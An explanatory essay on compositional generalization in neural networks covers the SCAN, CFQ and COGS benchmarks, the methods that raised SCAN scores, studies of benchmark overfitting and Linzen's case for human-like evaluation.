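# Benchmark-driven and principle-driven research on compositional generalization

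## What compositional generalization is and how it is tested

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. People do this routinely, without noticing. For example, someone who has just learned the verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax" without having heard either phrase before. The example comes from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), and later papers often reuse it. The underlying idea is that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them, which linguists call Frege's principle.

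Researchers have long disagreed about whether neural networks (programs that acquire their behaviour by adjusting numerical weights to fit examples) can do the same. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and his allies held that networks could not capture this regularity because they work by association. The networks of that period were small, but by 2017 much larger ones dominated machine translation, where almost every sentence is new, so the question needed asking again.

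### SCAN and the verb "jump"

Lake and Baroni tested compositional generalization with SCAN, a synthetic suite (a set of training and test examples generated by hand-written rules). The learner translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" puts two left turns before the jump, "thrice" repeats the walk, and "and" joins the two results. SCAN has 13 input words, six actions and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation.

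Results depend heavily on the split, the division of the data into training and test examples. Lake and Baroni first split the commands at random, using 80% for training. They tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word while updating an internal memory, and the best translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. One network reached about 93% even when only 4% of the commands were used for training. The test commands were all new, but they closely resembled training commands. For example, each half of the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" occurred 83 times in the training set. Such test data are called in-distribution because they come from the same process as the training data, while out-of-distribution test data differ systematically from the training data.

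A compositional split makes the training and test sets differ by keeping chosen combinations out of training. In SCAN's "add jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only as a one-word command, along with every simple and composed command for the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test set contains the composed commands with "jump". Lake and Baroni made the bare command about a tenth of all training presentations, so the word was not rare. The best network got 1.2% of the test commands right, and the configuration that had done best across all the experiments got 0.08%.

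The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%, and the contrast is instructive. The action LTURN also turns up in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it at work in many longer sequences. JUMP appeared in the translation of "jump" and nowhere else. When Lake and Baroni added eight composed "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalize, then, but they needed many more examples than a rule-follower would. (That people would manage with none was something Lake and Baroni suspected and did not test in this study.)

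Lake and Baroni argued that the training data contain all the evidence a learner needs, so a failure can't be explained just by the test differing from the training. From "run twice" and "walk twice", a learner can extract the rule that the translation of "x twice" is the translation of x, two times over, and then apply it to "jump". They made the same argument for a second split, which trains on commands needing up to 22 actions and tests on those needing 24 to 48. Every word and modifier in the test commands is familiar, but the best network reached only 20.8% accuracy. Part of that failure came from ending answers too soon, since accuracy rose to 60.2% when the experimenters supplied the correct length of each answer.

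*Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula et al., 2018) added splits in which even the target verb is familiar from training, and only a phrase such as "jump around right" is new. By then SCAN had many splits, each based on a researcher's intuition about which combinations to withhold.

### CFQ and compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced the intuitive idea of compositional generalization with a measurement. They call the primitive elements of an example its atoms and the ways of combining them its compounds. If the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a good test set would contain "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?", because these questions combine the same atoms into different compounds.

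Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions or CFQ, holds 239,357 English questions, each with a matching query in SPARQL, a language for searching databases. The task is semantic parsing, the translation of ordinary sentences into a formal representation of their meaning. Since 443 rules generate the whole set, Keysers and colleagues could record which rules went into each question (the atoms) and which combinations of rules (the compounds). They then compared how often each one occurs in training and in test. If item $k$ has the share $p_k$ in training and $q_k$ in test, the similarity of the two distributions is

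$$C_\alpha = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

and the divergence is $1 - C_\alpha$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

For atoms they set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which treats training and test alike. For compounds they chose 0.1, because they considered it more important whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often. For example, if a compound makes up the entire test set and 1% of the training set, the divergence is 0.9 with $\alpha$ at 0.5 but only about 0.37 with $\alpha$ at 0.1, since the lower $\alpha$ gives more credit for the compound occurring in training at all.

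A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split makes compound divergence as high as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. A search procedure builds the split by assigning examples to training or test one at a time, sometimes removing one, and keeping both divergences near their targets. On CFQ, this gives a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with zero for a random split.

Keysers and colleagues trained three standard architectures on about 96,000 questions each. The Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, scored 98.5% on a random split and 17.9% on the MCD splits, and the other two did about the same. On MCD splits of SCAN, no architecture exceeded 6.1%. Between the random and MCD extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, and differences in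 sentence length for 11 to 22%. This is a strong relationship, but it was found in three architectures trained from scratch on rule-generated data.

### COGS, new words and new structures

COGS takes its tests from linguistics. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wrote a grammar for a fragment of English and paired each sentence with a logical form, a notation for who did what to whom. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

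`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers give each word's position, counted from zero. So x1 is a hedgehog, x2 is an eating event, the hedgehog is the agent of that event, and the cake is what the event affects. The asterisk marks a definite noun, "the cake" rather than "a cake". An answer counts as correct only if it matches this string exactly.

The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the generalization test set covers 21 kinds of gap with a thousand sentences each. For example, the word "hedgehog" appears in training only as the subject of a sentence, and in the test the learner must interpret it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalization, where the word is new to its position but the learner has seen the sentence structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional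 Parsers* (2022) describes it, a little dismissively, as learning to fill fixed templates.

In structural generalization, by contrast, a whole phrase structure appears in a new position. The COGS training data contain phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), while the test uses them as subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). Two other structural cases involve nesting. For example, the training data contain clauses inside clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") to a depth of at most two, while the test uses depths of three to twelve.

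Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two versions of the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. All three scored 96 to 99% in-distribution. On the generalization set, the Transformer averaged 35% and the LSTMs 32% and 16%, and scores varied by several points between runs that differed only in their random starting state. Nearly all the correct outputs were on lexical cases. Accuracy on the structural cases was zero or close to it, including at nesting depths of three to five, which people are known to understand. Making the Transformer five times larger did not help. Giving each new word a hundred training examples instead of one did help, but only on the lexical cases, which were the only ones the change applied to.

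Only three of the 21 cases in COGS are structural, so a model that fails all three completely can still score almost 86%.

COGS and CFQ also differ in what they count as a new combination. In COGS, the critical combination of word or phrase and grammatical role never occurs in training, and a linguist can say what it is. CFQ's MCD splits shift the frequencies of thousands of rule combinations at once, and Kim and Linzen objected that the resulting difference between training and test need not correspond to any principled linguistic distinction. However, MCD splits test more broadly, since they do not depend on anyone's choice of which gap to test.

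### Why the training data do not settle the answer

All three suites rely on the fact that any finite set of examples is compatible with more than one rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) show this with English questions in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*. A network that learns to turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" might have learned to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, or it might just as well have learned to move whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give the same answer on every question in the training set. They give different answers for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the main-clause rule produces "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the other produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?".

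A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these rules when both fit its training data equally well. McCoy and colleagues found different preferences in LSTMs and GRUs, two similar types of network that engineers often treat as interchangeable. When both were trained on the same data with the same attention mechanism (a component that lets the network look back over the input), the typical GRU began its question with the main-clause auxiliary 78% of the time, compared with 5% for the typical LSTM.

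Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, applied the idea to a miniature version of SCAN. Their networks learned a one-word translation for each of a set of symbols, and saw the modifier "thrice" with only some of them. Two rules fit the training data. Either "thrice" always triples the output, or it triples the output only for the symbols seen with it and otherwise does nothing. After 36 examples with "thrice", 75% of the convolutional networks (which process a sentence through small sliding windows) applied the first rule to the remaining symbols without error, while 82% of the Transformers applied the second without error. The bias also depended on the number of examples. With only six, the convolutional networks favored the second rule too, as measured by how compactly a network can encode the outputs each rule predicts.

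Researchers can therefore try to fix a failure on "add jump" by changing the learner so that it is more likely to learn the compositional rule, or by changing the data so that the other rules no longer fit. Much of the later disagreement is about which to change and how to tell whether the change worked.

### From diagnosis to target

The suites began as diagnostic tools because the usual way of testing had hidden the problem. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, illustrates this with the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Paid workers wrote many of the examples, and they often created contradictions by just inserting "not". A network can learn this pattern and label any example with a negation a contradiction. When the data is split randomly into training and test sets, the test set contains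 the same pattern, so the shortcut earns a high score. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, did well on such a test set, yet it was likely to classify "the suspect followed the detective" as following from "the detective followed the suspect".

Researchers also develop new methods to do better on these tests. Keysers and colleagues offered CFQ as a "yardstick", and Kim and Linzen proposed COGS as a way to measure progress. By 2020, according to *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020), SCAN had become "a de facto standard benchmark" and had inspired a series of new techniques, some with perfect scores on the "jump" test and many tailored to SCAN. Lake and Baroni had warned in their original paper that special copying mechanisms might solve SCAN and do little for anything else, but researchers still test new methods on these benchmarks.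 *ReCOGS* (2023) counts COGS among the most widely used suites of its kind, while disputing what it measures. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports results for a new training method on what it treats as the four standard tests: SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery, a set of geography questions.

Researchers have drawn three lessons from this history. Benchmark-driven researchers develop and choose methods by their scores on shared suites, expecting steady gains on SCAN, CFQ and COGS to add up to the general ability. Principle-driven researchers, with Linzen as a leading advocate, start from an account of how people generalize and derive both the learner's biases and the tests from it. A third group relies on general-purpose models and on more and better training data. This can mean pretraining on large amounts of text, which Furrer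 and colleagues compare with the specialized designs, or training on more varied sentence structures, as Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) propose in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*.

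## The case for developing methods against shared benchmarks

Benchmark-driven research follows the common task method, a practice about thirty years older than SCAN. The statistician David Donoho describes it in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). Competitors all try to predict the same thing from a public set of training data, and a referee reports each entry's score on test data that the competitors cannot see. Donoho calls this arrangement, together with the habit of judging models by their predictions, the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

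He takes the history from the linguist Mark Liberman. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, wrote scathing assessments of machine translation and speech recognition, and American funding for both fields dried up. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, resumed funding speech recognition in the mid-1980s, but now required the teams it paid to work on the same task and accept the same automatic scoring. This let a sponsor tell real progress from a well-rehearsed demonstration. Liberman noticed that under this system error rates tended to fall by a fairly steady percentage each year, mostly through small improvements, and that researchers kept finding new uses for the shared data.

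The same argument applies to compositional generalization. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge of 1988 came with no number attached, so it was hard to say when a network had met it. SCAN's "add jump" split has 7,706 test commands, and anyone who claims to have built a compositional network can run it on them. A score of 1.2% is hard to explain away. Lake and Baroni could also build the test without knowing how to pass it, and the people who later did well on it came from psychology departments, company laboratories and research on program synthesis. They did not have to agree about how the mind works, only about how to keep score. (Even Linzen, who wants a different kind of evaluation, grants that leaderboards can be productive.)

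Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, makes a more modest version of the case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Models' benchmark scores often fail to hold on other data, but their ranking tends to hold, and the ranking is what researchers need to choose between methods. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites Hardt's book in calling benchmarks "the compass of modern machine learning", though most of the paper is about how benchmarks can be manipulated.

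### From 1.2% to 100% on SCAN

The first improvements on "add jump" came from ordinary networks. Bastings and colleagues reached 12.5% in 2018 with a GRU. They also noticed that in SCAN each action depends very little on the actions before it, so a network doesn't need the usual feedback from its last output. Dessì and Baroni got 69.2% from a convolutional network in 2019. Several groups then designed methods with SCAN in mind. Furrer and colleagues point out that most of these methods rely on the observation that a learner can translate single words ("jump" becomes JUMP) separately from structure ("x twice after y" becomes y x x).

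A standard network mixes the two, because its representation of a word also carries information about the neighbouring words. As Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019) explain in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, the network can therefore learn the bad rule that no command of more than one word produces the action JUMP, which fits every example in the "add jump" training set.

Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, tried to block such rules by giving the network two streams. They took the idea from research suggesting that the brain has partly separate systems for grammar and word meaning. In the meaning stream, each word $x_j$ gets a vector $m_j = W_m x_j$ that depends on that word and nothing else. In the structure stream, an LSTM reads the command in both directions and gives each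 position a vector $h_j$ built from the words around it. At output step $i$ the network compares its current state with every $h_j$. This comparison yields attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which add up to one, and the network then computes

$$d_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, m_j$$

and reads the next action off $d_i$. The structure stream therefore controls only which word the network attends to, and the meaning of that word fixes the action. For "jump left twice", the attention should go to "left", "jump", "left" and "jump" in turn, which gives LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. A network that has learned this pattern from "walk left twice" needs only one more fact, that "jump" means JUMP, and the training set contains it.

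This design reached a median of 91.0% on "add jump" over 25 runs, but the mean was 78.4% because most runs were nearly perfect and a few failed badly. When Russin and colleagues let information about word order into the meaning stream, accuracy fell to 42.3%, which is good evidence that the separation accounts for much of the design's accuracy. The separation is incomplete, though. The vector $h_j$ leaves out the word at position $j$, but the vectors for all the other positions still reflect it, so an unfamiliar "jump" can disturb the attention. Russin and colleagues suspected that small differences in how a network encodes "jump" caused the failed runs.

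Li and colleagues built a very similar network, usually called CGPS, and dealt with the leak. They divide the input into the information about which actions occur ($X_1$) and the information about their order ($X_2$), and divide the output in the same way into $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. If the actions depend only on $X_1$ and the order only on $X_2$, then

$$P(Y_1, Y_2 \mid X_1, X_2) = P(Y_1 \mid X_1)\, P(Y_2 \mid X_2).$$

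A model can learn both factors on the right from the training data, even if the combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ never occurs there. CGPS approximates this factorization by giving each word two short vectors, one for each kind of information. During training, it adds random noise to both vectors and penalizes large values, so that neither can carry much more information than its role requires.

CGPS scored 98.8% on "add jump", with little variation between runs. Li and colleagues then tested altered versions of it. With two vectors per word but no noise or penalty, accuracy averaged 14.1%. With noise and penalty but only one vector per word, it averaged 63.4%. Results varied widely between runs, but these averages suggest that limiting the information matters at least as much as having two vectors. Accuracy also dropped, to 68.8%, when the network received its own last output, as expected from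 Bastings and colleagues' findings.

### Building in the symmetry between words

Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, describe the same regularity with a concept from group theory. A function $f$ is equivariant to a change $g$ if it makes no difference whether the change comes before or after the function:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

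Here $x$ is a command, $f(x)$ is its translation, and $g$ swaps "jump" with "run" in commands and JUMP with RUN in translations. If the equation holds, a network that translates "run twice" correctly must also translate "jump twice" correctly. Gordon and colleagues hypothesize that the compositionality of language is a form of this symmetry. They built a network from layers that satisfy the equation whatever their weights, so the network does not have to learn the symmetry from examples.

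The network scored 99.1% on SCAN's "add jump" split. However, someone has to specify in advance which words are interchangeable and which actions go with them, which Furrer and colleagues see as the method's main limit. This limit is serious because much of what a learner has to work out on this split is that "jump" behaves like "run". Swapping words also doesn't help with longer commands, and the network scored 15.9% on SCAN's length split.

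### Recombining the training data

In *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, Andreas (2019) changed the training data instead of the network. His procedure, GECA, finds fragments of training examples that occur in the same context and treats them as interchangeable everywhere else. For example, "She picks the wug up" and "She puts the wug down" share the context "She … the wug …", so GECA may replace "picks … up" with "puts … down" in other examples. A fragment can include parts of both a command and its translation.

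The "add jump" training set contains "walk", translated as WALK, and "jump", translated as JUMP, as complete examples. Since neither has any surrounding text there, GECA treats them as interchangeable. In longer examples such as "walk thrice", it replaces "walk" with "jump" and WALK with JUMP, which produces "jump thrice" with the translation JUMP JUMP JUMP. GECA added 395 examples to the original 12,620. An ordinary LSTM trained on the enlarged set got 87% of the test commands right, compared with none before, although only 5% of those commands were among the added examples. Lake and Baroni had seen a similar effect when they added composed "jump" commands to the training set.

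GECA depends on a lucky feature of SCAN, whose training set also contains "run", "walk" and "look" as one-word commands. Without them, GECA would produce no new examples with "jump", and Andreas says that accuracy would fall to zero. He also calls the substitution principle "obviously wrong" as a claim about language. GECA would infer from English pairs like the noun "record" and the verb "record" that nouns and verbs are generally interchangeable. He argues that the method can still help if the wrong examples do less damage than the shortage of data they make up for.

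The researcher must also decide how long a fragment may be and how much of its surroundings to compare. In *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021) found that comparing two words on each side instead of one raised accuracy on SCAN's MCD splits from 22.8% to 24.9% but lowered it on the other splits.

### Learning from many invented languages

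In *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019), Brenden Lake, one of SCAN's two creators, trains a network on a long series of small tasks, an approach called meta-learning. Each task is a version of SCAN in which the verbs have shuffled meanings, so that "jump" might mean LOOK in one task and WALK in the next. The network receives a few examples that reveal the current meanings and has to translate new commands. Memorizing a meaning for "jump" doesn't help, because the meaning keeps changing. The network has to learn to look up the verbs in the examples and to apply words like "twice", which have the same effect in every task. In the final test, the network received the true meanings of the verbs, applied the same procedure, and scored 99.9% on "add jump".

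Nye and colleagues used the same kind of practice to train a network that writes rules instead of translating commands. In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020), the network receives examples and writes a grammar, an explicit list of translation rules, which an ordinary program then applies. After training on many invented grammars, it could recover one equivalent to SCAN's own. It reached 100% on "add jump" and also on the length split, where the methods described so far had stayed at about 20% or below. Longer commands caused no errors because a rule for "and" works the same way however long the two halves are, and the program applies it without losing track of its position.

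Both methods require someone to write or generate practice tasks whose rules resemble those of the test. Furrer and colleagues consider this a disadvantage of the whole approach, because it requires knowing roughly what the target grammar looks like. That knowledge is available for SCAN because Lake and Baroni published its grammar.

### What the scores add up to

Furrer and colleagues collected the published scores on the most popular splits. The "around right" split withholds that phrase for every verb, so the learner has to work out its meaning from "around left" and the other uses of "right".

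| Method | "Add jump" | "Around right" | Length | Help beyond a standard network and the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two streams (Russin and colleagues) | 91.0% (median) | 28.9% | 15.2% | Separation of meaning and structure |
| CGPS (Li and colleagues) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 20.3% | The same separation, with noise and penalty; different settings for "around right" |
| Equivariant network (Gordon and colleagues) | 99.1% | 92.0% | 15.9% | List of interchangeable words and their actions |
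| GECA (Andreas) | 87% | 82% | not reported | Substitution rule with hand-set limits on fragments |
| Meta-learning (Lake) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6% | Practice tasks with shuffled meanings |
| Grammar synthesis (Nye and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Practice tasks from related grammars |

A supporter of the common task method would call this a success. The best score on "add jump" rose from 1.2% to 100% in under three years. Negative results were also easy to see. Four of the five methods with a length score stayed near the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni had reported in 2017, so a researcher in 2020 knew that generalizing to longer sequences was still an open problem. That year Liu and colleagues introduced LANE, which has two cooperating modules. One repeatedly picks out a phrase and replaces it with a variable, and the other translates the phrase. According to Furrer and colleagues, LANE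 scored 100% on the "add jump", "around right", length and MCD splits of SCAN, without the lists or practice tasks that some of the other methods needed.

Later researchers could also build directly on earlier methods. Jiang and Bansal (2021), in *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, rebuilt CGPS on a Transformer and used it as their starting point. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, modeled a new equivariant network on Gordon and colleagues'. Shared benchmarks also make new results easy to compare with old ones. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, report 47.8% on "add jump" and about 20% on "around right" for a method that finds reusable templates in the training data. These scores are far below what other methods achieved in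 2019, but the method needs neither a new architecture nor extra data. They argue that the methods with near-perfect scores either require added training data or change the architecture in ways that nobody has proven to scale beyond these benchmarks.

The table also contains scores that are not directly comparable, such as 99.9% after practice on shuffled versions of SCAN and 91.0% from the training set alone. In Donoho's description, all competitors start from the same data, and here they did not. Furrer and colleagues helpfully mark methods that use additional knowledge with an asterisk, but which methods should have one is debatable. GECA has one, although Andreas stresses that it uses only the training set. It relies on an assumption about language rather than extra data, and if that counts as additional knowledge, the two-stream networks should have an asterisk too.

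### Whether a test set wears out

A second worry applies to all common tasks. If hundreds of researchers try their ideas on one test set and publish those that score well, some of the published methods may have done well because of peculiarities in that test set. In Donoho's scheme the referee hides the test data, but the scores still leak information about them. Defenders of benchmarks can cite several studies that looked for this effect and found little of it.

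Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known of these checks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for most of a decade. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. They tested dozens of existing models on the new images. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

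The pattern of the drops is evidence against overfitting, even though the drops themselves look like proof of it. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test images, the latest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most, but the best models lost the least. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the images whose labels human workers agreed on most strongly, the drop disappeared.

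Later work has mostly strengthened this reading. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in how Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images. The matching relied on how often workers accepted an image's label, which is a noisy measure with only a handful of workers per image, so some new images qualified by luck and were harder than they seemed. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 handwritten digits left out of the test set of MNIST, perhaps the most heavily used dataset in the field, and again found slightly lower scores and much the same ranking of models.

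Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, offers a cleaner experiment on overfitting. Contestants submit predictions for a whole test set, but until the contest closes they see their score on only one part of it. The final ranking uses the other part, so a model tuned to the visible part should do worse on the hidden one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores across 120 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though contestants could submit repeatedly. Where the scores diverged, the test set was typically small or the two parts were not random samples of the same data.

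This evidence covers people who see scores, but not developers who train on the test data, which can happen when the data are public. Gordienko and colleagues calculate how many of a benchmark's datasets a model would have to be trained on to come first overall. They treat each dataset as a voter that ranks the models, and assume that training on a dataset puts a model at the top of that dataset's ranking and changes nothing else. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks for language models, the typical model would have to be trained on 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages the scores, and on 22 if it counts how many rivals a model beats on each task. A good scoring rule therefore makes cheating harder. The true numbers could be lower, because training on one task may well improve the score on a similar one.

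### New data of the same kind

The obvious objection is that the ImageNet and Kaggle studies tested models on new data much like the old. Recht and colleagues took great care to make their photographs resemble the originals, and Kaggle's hidden part is usually a random sample of the same test set. These studies show that a ranking holds on new data from the same or nearly the same source, which is not what a compositional split tests.

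SCAN's "add jump" test set cannot be replaced with a fresh sample, because the grammar generates only a finite number of composed "jump" commands and the test set already contains practically all of them. A method that scores 100% therefore has no room left to overfit in the sense that Roelofs and colleagues measured. It may still be tailored to verbs that always map to one action, or to a grammar with 13 words, and testing it on more "jump" commands would not reveal this.

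Miller and colleagues (2020) come closest to testing both things at once, in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They built four new test sets for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages that researchers had competed on for years. On new Wikipedia passages, they found no sign of overfitting. On newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, the models' scores fell by an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points respectively, while human scores barely fell. The models that did better on the original test set mostly did better on the new ones too, which is consistent with Hardt's point about rankings. But a change of topic and style is a mild shift compared with a compositional split.

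The scores that Furrer and colleagues collected contain a counterexample for compositional splits. On "add jump", the two-stream network scores 91.0% and a plain Transformer scores 1.0%. On "around right", which uses the same 13 words and the same grammar, the Transformer scores higher, at 53.3% to 28.9%.

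## The case for human-like biases and generalization-focused evaluation

Two networks can rank differently on different SCAN splits, so researchers have to decide what a score should reward. Tal Linzen's 2020 position paper addresses that decision, and its scope is broader than SCAN. Linzen criticized the standard way of evaluating language models at the time, which he called Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed (PAID) evaluation.

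Under PAID, researchers first pretrain a network to predict words in a body of text of any size. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a particular task. They test it on in-distribution data, meaning more examples from the same source as the fine-tuning set, and do not adjust the score for the amount of pretraining text.

Linzen's objections to both features depend on his goal, a model that learns language as efficiently as people do and extends it to new structures as they do. He grants that machine translation had improved a great deal over the previous decade, but argues that PAID steers research in a direction "at best orthogonal" to human-like generalization. Someone who doesn't share his goal can accept most of the argument without changing their research.

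### What a leaderboard compares

The argument starts from how little language exposure people need. Recordings made around an MIT professor's child between the ages of 9 and 24 months captured about eight million words that the child heard or said. Children in poorer Western families hear around three million words a year. The Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, spend about one-fifteenth as much time per hour talking to their children as highly educated American families do. Linzen estimates that a person can expect to encounter fewer than 100 million words before adulthood.

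Language models had passed that figure long before. By Linzen's estimates, BERT (October 2018) learned from 3.3 billion words, XLNet (June 2019) from about 13 billion, RoBERTa (July 2019) from about 28 billion and T5 (October 2019) from about 130 billion. The amount of training text grew roughly fortyfold in a year. Linzen calculated most of these figures from file sizes and the average length of an English word, because the papers did not use a common unit.

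T5 scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a leaderboard that averages results on several language-understanding tasks. BERT had scored more than 20 points lower a few months earlier, and untrained human annotators scored 89.8%. But T5 and BERT are both Transformers with similar training objectives, and differ mainly in scale. When models differ in architecture, training text and computing power, a researcher can't tell from their ranking which of these caused the gap in scores.

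Linzen also thinks that such rankings influence what researchers build. A network that learned unusually well from tens of millions of words would score below T5 on SuperGLUE, and its designers would have little reason to continue. He points to networks with explicit symbolic structure, which are harder to scale up but do well on smaller datasets. His most speculative claim, which he qualifies with "for all we know", is that the architectures that rank highest under PAID may work well only with far more data than a person gets.

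### Shortcuts that a random split hides

Linzen's other objection is that models can score well on in-distribution test data by using shortcuts, such as labelling any sentence with "not" a contradiction. "The man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping", but a model using this shortcut would label the second sentence a contradiction.

Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS to catch shortcuts of this kind. Linzen describes it in a 2019 talk, *How well do neural NLP systems generalize?* The three suspected that networks judge whether one sentence implies another by checking whether it contains all the other's words. This check usually gives the right answer in the standard data, but it gives the wrong answer when the same words describe a different event. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", and "The lawyer near the doctor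 danced" doesn't imply "The doctor danced". For each version of the shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates on which it works and five on which it fails. BERT scored 84% on the standard test, but HANS exposed its confusion between the detective and the suspect.

A second reason to distrust averages, given in the same talk, is that most sentences are easy. A network can choose between "is" and "are" in "The keys are rusty" by looking only at the word before the verb. "The ratio of men to women is not clear" is harder, because the noun nearest the verb is plural and the subject is singular, but such sentences are rare and barely affect an average. Ke Tran, Arianna Bisazza and Christof Monz compared a Transformer with a recurrent network in 2018. The Transformer predicted words about as well overall, with a perplexity of 67.06 against 69.14 (lower is better), but it was worse at this kind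 of agreement.

More data can repair some of these failures. BERT improved on HANS and on other tests of syntax when researchers added examples like those in HANS to its training set. Linzen concludes that BERT can use syntax if the training signal is strong enough, but relies on other cues when they work. Its sensitivity to word order also varies widely between training runs that differ only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples. People assume from the start that understanding a sentence involves its syntax, and Linzen suspects it would be hard to persuade them otherwise. He wants evaluations that favor learners with a similar bias, so that researchers don't have to find and patch each shortcut separately.

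### A different leaderboard

Linzen wants to keep leaderboards, and his dispute with benchmark-driven researchers is mostly about what should earn a high score. He thinks that "hill climbing on a metric" lets some groups build good tests, others propose models, and others with enough computers train them. But he complains that the groups with the computers competed on PAID benchmarks, while other researchers documented the resulting models' failures in papers that had little effect on later models. He therefore proposes another competition with different rules, the Generalization Leaderboard.

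Under the new rules, every model would learn from the same pretraining text. Separate rankings could cover smaller and smaller portions of it, including some below 100 million words, and one ranking could use only recordings of adults talking to children. Models would also have to learn each of several languages separately, from matched amounts of text. Linzen rules out training a model on English first and then transferring what it learned to other languages, because children don't need English to learn them.

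Experts would write these tests, which Linzen calls normative, as controlled examples that express how someone ought to do the task, and would design them so that shortcuts fail. In adversarial testing, by contrast, a researcher takes an example that a particular model gets right and alters it until the model fails, so the test depends on that model's weaknesses. Experts cost more than crowdworkers, but Linzen expects the better data to be worth it.

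Linzen proposes that no one fine-tune on the test suite. A model would instead learn what the task is from a separate dataset, preferably from few examples. He argues that any dataset probably contains regularities its makers didn't intend, and that a model trained on part of the dataset can exploit them in the rest. He also proposes that researchers report results for each task and linguistic phenomenon, though he admits that position papers often call for this. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, already reported separate scores, and few people paid attention to them. So he suggests alternative summary scores that would reward a large gain on one phenomenon even if small losses elsewhere cancel it in the average.

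SCAN and COGS both meet his most basic demand, because their test sets differ systematically from their training sets, but they meet his other demands less well.

| Linzen's rule | SCAN | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| Same moderate pretraining text for all models | No pretraining in the original experiments, but no rule against it | The same |
| Several languages | Simplified English only | A fragment of English only |
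| Tests written by experts | Yes, guided by intuitions about which combinations to withhold | Yes, guided by linguistic distinctions |
| No training on the benchmark | No | No |
| Results by phenomenon | A score for each split | Scores for 21 cases, and an average |

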